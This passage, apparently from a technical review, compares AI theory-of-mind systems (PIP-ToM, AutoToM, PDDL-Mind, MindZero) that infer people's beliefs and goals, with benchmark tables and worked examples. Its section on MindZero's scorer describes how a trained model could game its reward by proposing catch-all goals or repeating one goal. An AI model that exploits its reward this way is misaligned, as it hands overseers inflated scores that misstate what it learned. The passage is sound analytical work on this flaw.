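The minimum caps the result at 1, so a score of 0.7 multiplied by a factor of 2 becomes 1 instead of 1.4. Factors for what someone perceived range from about 0.45 to 2, and those for actions from about 0.34 to 1.75. Some factors for the effect of a remark are as low as 0.01, which almost rules out an answer.

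### An empty cabinet and an unopened dishwasher

Suppose David is looking for a wine glass. He has opened the left cabinet and found it empty, but he hasn't opened the dishwasher. The question is which of the two he thinks has a glass in it. The scores from AutoToM in this table are invented, and the factor for the cabinet is the lowest in the range for perception:

| | Left cabinet | Dishwasher |
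|---|---|---|
| In David's store | opened, no glass | nothing |
| Old score | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Factor | 0.45 | 1 |
| New score | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Probability after rescaling | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Before the adjustment, the cabinet had a probability of 0.55. David's search is evidence against the cabinet. The dishwasher is unknown to him, so its score stays the same.

Suppose the dishwasher is also empty. The full description of the kitchen includes this fact, but David does not know it. If the program used the full description, it would also multiply the dishwasher's score by 0.45, giving 0.225. The cabinet would return to 0.55, and the program would infer that David expects a glass in the one place he has already checked.

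BIP-ALM makes the same distinction by crossing searched places off its list. PDDL-Mind makes it less directly, because its list of seen objects grows only when a person sees an object. An empty cabinet adds nothing, so the language model has to infer from the list of actions that David opened the door.

In PIP-ToM, an absence can still count as evidence if the claim makes it informative. This presumably covers cases such as someone seeing chips and not taking them.

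### Which parts matter

Liao and colleagues gave PIP-ToM and AutoToM the same event records and ran both with GPT-4o. They also removed each of PIP-ToM's two main parts in turn. Without separate stores, the factors used the complete record of events. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Questions | AutoToM | PIP-ToM | No separate stores | No typed claims or factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household search, belief | 96.67 | 99.67 | 97.67 | 96.67 |
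| Household search, goal | 69.33 | 90.33 | 76.00 | 70.50 |
| MuMA-ToM, belief | 88.33 | 96.67 | 96.00 | 86.83 |
| MuMA-ToM, helping or hindering | 77.00 | 84.33 | 84.67 | 67.67 |
| MuMA-ToM, belief about a goal | 79.00 | 96.67 | 87.67 | 86.33 |

PIP-ToM averages 95.0 per cent on household searches and 92.56 per cent on MuMA-ToM. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 adds half a point on household searches and two points on MuMA-ToM, so using a strong model matters much less with PIP-ToM than without it. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, PIP-ToM scores 84.17 per cent on household searches, compared with 65.00 for AutoToM and 58.17 for the model alone.

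Separate stores make no real difference to questions about helping and hindering. The typed claims contribute more because they relate Mary's words to her beliefs, and knowing only that she heard or said something is not enough to judge her intentions. PDDL-Mind still scores higher on these questions, at 92.0 per cent.

The household goal questions need both parts. To test whether they also need inverse planning, Liao and colleagues had a version of the system answer directly by matching each claim to the stored evidence wherever it could. It could do this for 290 of the 300 household belief questions, and it answered all 290 correctly. It could do this for 185 of the goal questions but answered only 66 per cent of them correctly, compared with 88 per cent for the full system on the same questions. On this test, a good record of who saw what was enough to answer nearly all the belief questions,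 while the goal questions also required judging why someone with that goal would act that way.

### Moving an object in and out of sight

Ordinary test scores don't show whether a system responds to a change for the right reason. Liao and colleagues therefore adapted 50 HiToM stories into sets of four. In every version, a character sees an object in one place, and then someone moves it to one of two new places. The character sees the move in only two of the four versions. A system should change its answer about the character's belief only when the character saw the move.

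All the systems used GPT-4o, and all located the object itself correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. The table shows how often, in per cent, they were right about the character's belief:

| System | All belief questions | Both unseen moves right | All four versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 57.0 | 32 | 6 |
| AutoToM | 57.5 | 40 | 18 |
| PIP-ToM, no separate stores | 61.0 | 12 | 12 |
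| PIP-ToM | 98.5 | 98 | 96 |

When the character did not see the object move, separate stores raised PIP-ToM's accuracy from 22 to 99 per cent. Without the stores, all 78 wrong answers in these cases gave the object's real location. When the character saw the move, accuracy went from 100 to 98 per cent, so the stores did not simply make the system favour the old location, as some prompts do.

However, 22 per cent is a low starting point. GPT-4o alone got both unseen moves right in 32 per cent of the stories, so it must have answered at least 32 per cent of the individual questions correctly, and AutoToM at least 40 per cent. When the factors use the complete record, they evidently bias the answers further towards facts the character doesn't know. The gain from 22 to 99 per cent therefore measures the value of the stores within PIP-ToM. The improvement over AutoToM is smaller, though still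 large.

Leaked knowledge was often harder to spot in the ordinary tests. Liao and colleagues examined 121 questions that the full system answered correctly but the version without separate stores got wrong. In 76 of them, the error seemed to involve facts the person lacked, but only 22 of these answers simply matched the real state of the world. In 37 others, the system used an event unknown to the person to explain what someone did.

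### Made-up factors and clean records

Liao and colleagues call PIP-ToM's factors heuristic. They are not probabilities, and multiplying scores by them can distort the evidence in two ways. First, scores are capped at 1, so 0.9 and 0.6 both become 1 when multiplied by 2, which erases the difference between them. Second, the same action can count twice. Suppose AutoToM gives opening the fridge a likelihood of 0.50 if David wants milk and 0.25 if he wants a book, a ratio of 2. If the program then treats the action as support for milk and multiplies the milk score by 1.75, the ratio rises to 3.5 without any new action by David.

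The accuracy doesn't depend much on the exact values of the factors. When Liao and colleagues weakened or strengthened all of them by raising them to the power of 0.75 or 1.25, GPT-5.4's average on each test changed by at most two points. But they did not compare the system's confidence with people's, although Zhang and colleagues did this for AutoToM. A final score of 0.65 does not necessarily mean a probability of 65 per cent.

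Both systems also depend on rules that suit the tests. For each family of questions, PIP-ToM has an adapter that selects the mental state to infer and the relations to compare. A prompt it uses for nested beliefs includes the rule that people can observe everything in their location, "including objects inside containers". That works for HiToM, but in a household search it would mean that David knows what is in the unopened dishwasher. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of mental state may need new fields and factors.

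When GPT-4o had to write PDDL-Mind's rules itself from one example per test, instead of using the prepared ones, the score fell from 88.3 to 74.9 per cent on household searches and from 88.8 to 78.9 per cent on MuMA-ToM. The household test suits prepared rules especially well, because 17 of the 24 verbs in its stories amount to one of three actions and the program can ignore the rest. Yi and colleagues accept that their gains may partly reflect this fit, and suggest harder tests in which the same verb means different things, as "move" does with a chess piece and a box.

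PDDL-Mind reads only text, and PIP-ToM receives an ordered list of events that already includes cues about who could see or hear them, so neither system has to work out what happened from raw video. The test with seen and unseen moves shows that PIP-ToM uses those cues correctly, but not that it could tell from a camera whether David was looking when someone moved the glass. Liao and colleagues have not tested how errors in the event record affect the answers. A single wrong entry could cause repeated errors, because the system would use it for every later question about what David knows.

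## Training a model to propose goals that explain actions (MindZero)

PDDL-Mind and PIP-ToM answer questions about a search that is already over, so a slow answer does little harm. A household helper has to recognize that someone is setting the table while there is still time to help, and it has to revise its guess after each action. MindZero (2026) moves the slow part of inverse planning into training, where a small model learns to propose several likely goals in one call. The model learns only from people's actions.

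### Helping before the task is done

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Online Watch-And-Help, the household test that MindZero uses. Someone in a simulated home does a chore, such as setting a table or filling the fridge, while a helper watches and joins in without knowing the goal. There are five kinds of chore, and varying the objects, their number and their destination gives 661 possible goals.

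A chore in MindZero's training data lasts about 48 steps. Scoring all 661 goals at every step would take about 32,000 language-model calls, at one call per goal, and scoring 20 goals would take nearly 1,000.

Puig and colleagues reduced the work by training a neural network to suggest 20 goals at a time. For each goal, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps, and the program discards the goal if the person does something that isn't in the plan. The method still needs a planner, and its network was trained on up to 6,000 episodes with known goals.

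Their program for choosing how to help, which MindZero reuses, considers small results such as getting a plate onto the kitchen table. It gives each one a value:

value = probability that it is needed × steps saved − helper's steps − penalty for disturbing the home

The steps saved are the person's steps minus the helper's. Suppose fetching a plate would take the person 30 steps and the helper 10. Ignoring the penalty, if the plate is needed with probability 0.9, the value of fetching it is 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, so the helper should fetch it. At a probability of 0.4, the value is −2, so the helper should wait. A helper that was overconfident about the goal would fetch the plate too early.

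### A reward that needs no labels

In MindZero, a model with 3 to 8 billion parameters reads the scene and the person's actions so far. It writes a list of hypotheses with a probability for each, ten for household chores and two in a simpler grid world. During training, a separate scorer estimates how likely the actions were under each hypothesis. Zhang, Lu and colleagues use this reward:

R = Σ qᵢ log[P(actions | hypothesisᵢ) × P(hypothesisᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

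Here qᵢ is the probability the model gave to hypothesis i. The first sum is high when the model puts most of its probability on plausible goals that explain the actions well. The rest of the formula is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are equal.

Suppose someone has taken a plate from a cabinet, and the model proposes that they are setting a table for one or for two. Each goal has a prior of 0.5, and the scorer gives the action a likelihood of 0.3 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The products are 0.15 and 0.10, so Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The table compares this answer with an overconfident one, using natural logarithms:

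| Model's probabilities | Weighted log term | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | −2.06 | 0.67 | −1.39 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | −1.92 | 0.20 | −1.72 |

The overconfident answer scores higher on the first term because it puts more weight on the better explanation, but it loses more from its lower entropy than it gains there. A split of 0.6 and 0.4 scores higher than any other split between these two goals. Without the entropy term, the best answer would put all the probability on a table for one.

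The highest possible reward for a given list is the logarithm of the sum of its products, here log 0.25. Once the probabilities are right, the model can increase its reward only by changing the list. The same reward therefore trains the model both to find good hypotheses and to assign them the right probabilities.

For each training example, the model writes 32 different answers, and the training algorithm makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Training doesn't use the true goal, whereas BIP-ALM's fine-tuning required the simulator's record of what each person wanted and believed.

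### When the scorer is wrong

In the grid world, the scorer is a planner and all goals have equal priors. In the household, the scorer is Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that stays unchanged. It estimates the likelihoods with prompts similar to AutoToM's and also judges how plausible each goal is.

At best, the trained model reproduces the probabilities that follow from the scorer's numbers. Suppose the scorer tends to treat any object a person has just seen as a likely goal, as GPT-4 did. Karen closes the microwave, leaving some chips inside, and the scorer gives her actions a likelihood of 0.2 if she wants chips and 0.1 if she wants a remote control. With equal priors, the model gets the highest reward by giving chips a probability of two-thirds. More training would only make this mistake more consistent, and the reward would not reveal it. The trained model could also pick up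 the distortions that wording causes in language-model likelihoods. Random errors do less damage because they tend to average out over thousands of examples.

The model can also learn to exploit the scorer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues explain that a goal that includes every object in the home gets a high likelihood because it fits almost anything the person picks up. The prior is meant to prevent this by giving low scores to such goals and to odd ones like putting an apple in the dishwasher.

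The model could also exploit the reward by repeating a goal. If it listed "a table for one" twice, at 0.5 each, the two products would be 0.15 and 0.15. The reward would rise from −1.39 to −1.20, although the list would contain only one distinct goal instead of two. A program that merged identical goals before calculating the reward would remove this incentive, but only if it also recognised reworded copies.

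Even so, a trained model can do better than the model that scores its proposed goals. On household questions, the best MindZero model scored 77.8 per cent, while Qwen3-235B scored 54.5 per cent when it answered directly and 67.5 per cent when used in AutoToM. In MindZero, as in LAIP, the large model only has to judge how well a given goal explains the actions, which seems to be easier than finding the goal.

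### Questions about goals and beliefs

Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested MindZero on question answering and live assistance, in both the grid world and the household. In the grid world, a simulated person walks around obstacles to pick up one of eight coloured objects and put it next to another. Each of the 300 test questions has two answer options, either for which object the person will pick up or for where they will take it. The household questions are the 600 from MMToM-QA.

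The table gives accuracy in per cent. A range covers the different small models, two in the grid world and three in the household:

| Method | Grid world | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Small models alone | 37.7–43.3 | 34.8–42.8 |
| Thought-tracing, small models | 50.3–56.7 | 43.5–54.5 |
| AutoToM, small models | 49.3–52.3 | 51.0–54.7 |
| MindZero, small models | 92.3–95.0 | 72.7–77.8 |
| GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning | 50.7 | 73.5 |
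| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.7 | 60.8 |
| AutoToM, best large model | 57.3 | 80.2 |

MindZero also uses much less computation than the other two methods. With Qwen3-4B, it takes about 13 trillion arithmetic operations to answer a household question, compared with 178 trillion for AutoToM and 291 trillion for thought-tracing. These figures exclude training, which took four high-end graphics processors, plus four more to run the scorer for the household tasks.

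The gap in the grid world is partly due to how closely MindZero's training matches the test. The simulated person nearly always takes the shortest path, which fits a planner's assumptions, so the scorer's likelihoods should be very accurate. Thought-tracing and AutoToM had to use a text version of the map because neither accepts images.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also trained MindZero on 4,866 examples that they made from MMToM-QA's training videos to resemble the household questions in the test. The goal examples paired an object that had been observed with one that had not. Choosing the unobserved object is close to the simple rule that solves the questions in which someone opens a container and takes nothing. The published results give only overall accuracy, so they don't show how much of the gain came from such a rule.

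Other systems have scored higher on the household questions. PIP-ToM scored 84.17 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model, and AutoToM scored 80.2 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. MindZero's advantage is that it comes fairly close to these scores with a single call to a small model.

### Working alongside someone

For live assistance, the measure is the speed-up, which is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number with help, minus 1. A speed-up of 25 per cent means that a chore of 100 steps takes 80. The table gives the speed-up in per cent and the computation for the household test in trillions of operations:

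| Source of the guesses | Grid world | Household | Computation, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random goal | 0.0 | −2.2 | |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 1.4 | 2.3 | 213 |
| MindZero, same model | 23.0 | 19.1 | 201 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 1.0 | 12.3 | 1,102 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 | undisclosed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 | 17.7 | undisclosed |

In the grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini kept changing their guesses. The helper changed direction each time and never picked anything up before the task ended. But the unaided models' prompts also lacked a useful hint that MindZero's prompt included, which was that the person always goes for the nearer object first.

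In the household comparison, MindZero reached about the same speed-up as Gemini with a model small enough to run locally, after training on only 20 episodes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say they trained and tested in different apartments, but their appendix lists one apartment in both sets.

Training did not help every model. Llama 3.2 3B could not write its guesses in the required format, so it first learned the format from the untrained Llama 3.1 8B's guesses. Its speed-up after the full training was only 4.3 per cent, apparently because those guesses were poor and it learned to make similar ones.

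Zhang, Lu and colleagues then removed parts of the method in turn, testing Qwen3-4B on the household chores. The speed-up fell from 19.1 per cent to 17.0 per cent without the prior. It fell to 10.3 per cent when the model could give only one hypothesis, and to 5.2 per cent without the entropy term. This matches the calculation for the plate, where the helper loses by acting on a goal it is too sure of.

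MindZero left AutoToM and thought-tracing out of its live tests because they were too slow. Excluding slow methods is reasonable for a real home, but the speed-up is measured in simulator steps, so a long wait between steps would not lower the score. In its own earlier test on 20 similar chores, AutoToM reached a speed-up of 27.7 per cent with GPT-4o. MindZero may therefore give up some accuracy for its speed, though the two tests are not directly comparable.

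There is probably still a lot of room for improvement. Puig and colleagues reported a speed-up of 129 per cent for a helper that knew the true goal, which cut the number of steps in the chore by more than half.

### Twelve people in a simulated home

Twelve people from Johns Hopkins University also did four of the household chores themselves, controlling the simulated person through a computer interface. The first column of results gives the average number of steps they took alone, and the others give the speed-up in per cent with each helper:

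| Chore | Steps alone | Qwen3-4B | MindZero | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 23.7 | 37.5 | 38.4 |
| B | 47 | −18.5 | 7.6 | 21.6 |
| C | 47 | 9.2 | 15.5 | 7.6 |
| D | 114 | −3.9 | 18.3 | 26.1 |
| Average | | 2.6 | 19.7 | 23.4 |

MindZero helped people on all four chores and did better than the untrained model on each, including two where the untrained model slowed people down. Its training on simulated behaviour evidently carries over to real people, at least when researchers tell them which chore to do.

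Zhang, Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between MindZero and Gemini, but this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. The reported standard errors match the variation across just four chore averages, and with so few, a four-point difference could easily fail to reach significance.

### Training the scorer instead

MindZero depends on a good scorer, and Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues worked on scoring in 2025. Their scalable Bayesian planner trains a small model to estimate how likely each action is, then uses it to steer a larger one. The planner still uses Bayes' rule to combine the likelihoods for every question. Unlike MindZero, it trains on the recorded goal and belief behind each action.

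In training, the small model first learns to predict recorded actions, as in BIP-ALM. It then learns from pairs of outputs to prefer a short, successful action over a long description or a failed action.

To steer the large model, the system multiplies its probabilities by the change that training made to the small one. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether it would be enough to combine the two models' scores directly, which amounts to multiplying their probabilities. The table gives accuracy on MMToM-QA in per cent, averaged over belief and goal questions:

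| Large model | Scores combined directly | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74.7 | 82.1 |

Direct combination carries over all of the small model's tendencies, including those it had before training. Suppose the small model gives "walk to the kitchen" a probability of 0.8 and "walk to the bedroom" 0.2, both before and after training, while the large model gives each 0.5. Multiplying the two models' probabilities and normalizing gives 0.8 and 0.2, even though training didn't change the small model's probabilities for this choice. Steering leaves the large model's probabilities at 0.5 each.

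The steering model can be even smaller. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter version with each of two 4-billion-parameter versions, one with narrower layers and the other with fewer layers. The steered 70-billion model's accuracy across the seven question types fell by only about one point with either. In settings such as outer space and a medieval castle, accuracy stayed between 78.0 and 79.1 per cent with the narrower version, but ranged from 72.2 to 77.9 per cent with the one that had fewer layers.

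Given only text, the 405-billion-parameter system scored 77.8 per cent. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues list 61.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.6 per cent for o3-mini, although o3-mini's score on this kind of question depends heavily on its reasoning-effort setting.

A live helper using this approach would need three models to score each action under each hypothesis, which is computation that MindZero avoids. The approach might be more useful for scoring during MindZero's training, when nobody is waiting for help.

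### A robot with four goals to consider

Scoring every goal is practical when there are few goals and the partners take turns. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, from August 2026, a person and a robot arm build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side. The robot must infer the person's picture while it builds towards its own.

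The robot considers four possible pictures, each with a starting probability of 0.25. For each picture, GPT-5.4 nano predicts what the person would do and compares the prediction with what the person did. The robot updates the probabilities from the results, plans its next move, and explains or discusses it aloud. A separate program rejects physically impossible moves.

Five graduate students worked with three versions of the robot. One had the full system, and one had the same system without the estimate of the person's goal. The third used a policy that had learned by reinforcement learning, with another trained policy as its partner. Trust is the average score on a questionnaire, which was 68.6 before the experiment:

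| Robot | Average steps | Trust afterwards | People who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.2 | 84.9 | 5 of 5 |
| No estimate of the goal | 6.4 | 81.1 | 5 of 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 57.1 | 1 of 5 |

The other four people gave up on the reinforcement-learning robot in frustration after 8 to 14 steps, so its average includes both finished and unfinished attempts. In simulation, two of these trained policies working together had succeeded in all ten trials, taking five steps on average. A trained policy paired with a language-model planner failed every time, so it had evidently learned to cooperate only with partners like itself.

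Inferring the goal saved 1.2 steps on average and raised trust by about four points, but with five people, these differences could easily be due to chance. The average probability of the correct picture rose after each update, which suggests that the inference worked, but there were only two updates per task. The person could also talk to the robot, so some of the evidence about their goal may have come from what they said.

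The researchers gave this robot its four candidate pictures in advance, and MindZero's household prompt lists the five kinds of chore. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of helpers that infer goals. People have to supply the possible goals and a model of how someone pursues them, and the helper doesn't predict what the person will want next. Other helpers learn a person's routine and carry out the next action themselves, without needing a list of goals. But they don't represent why the person acts, so they can't use those reasons to decide how to help.
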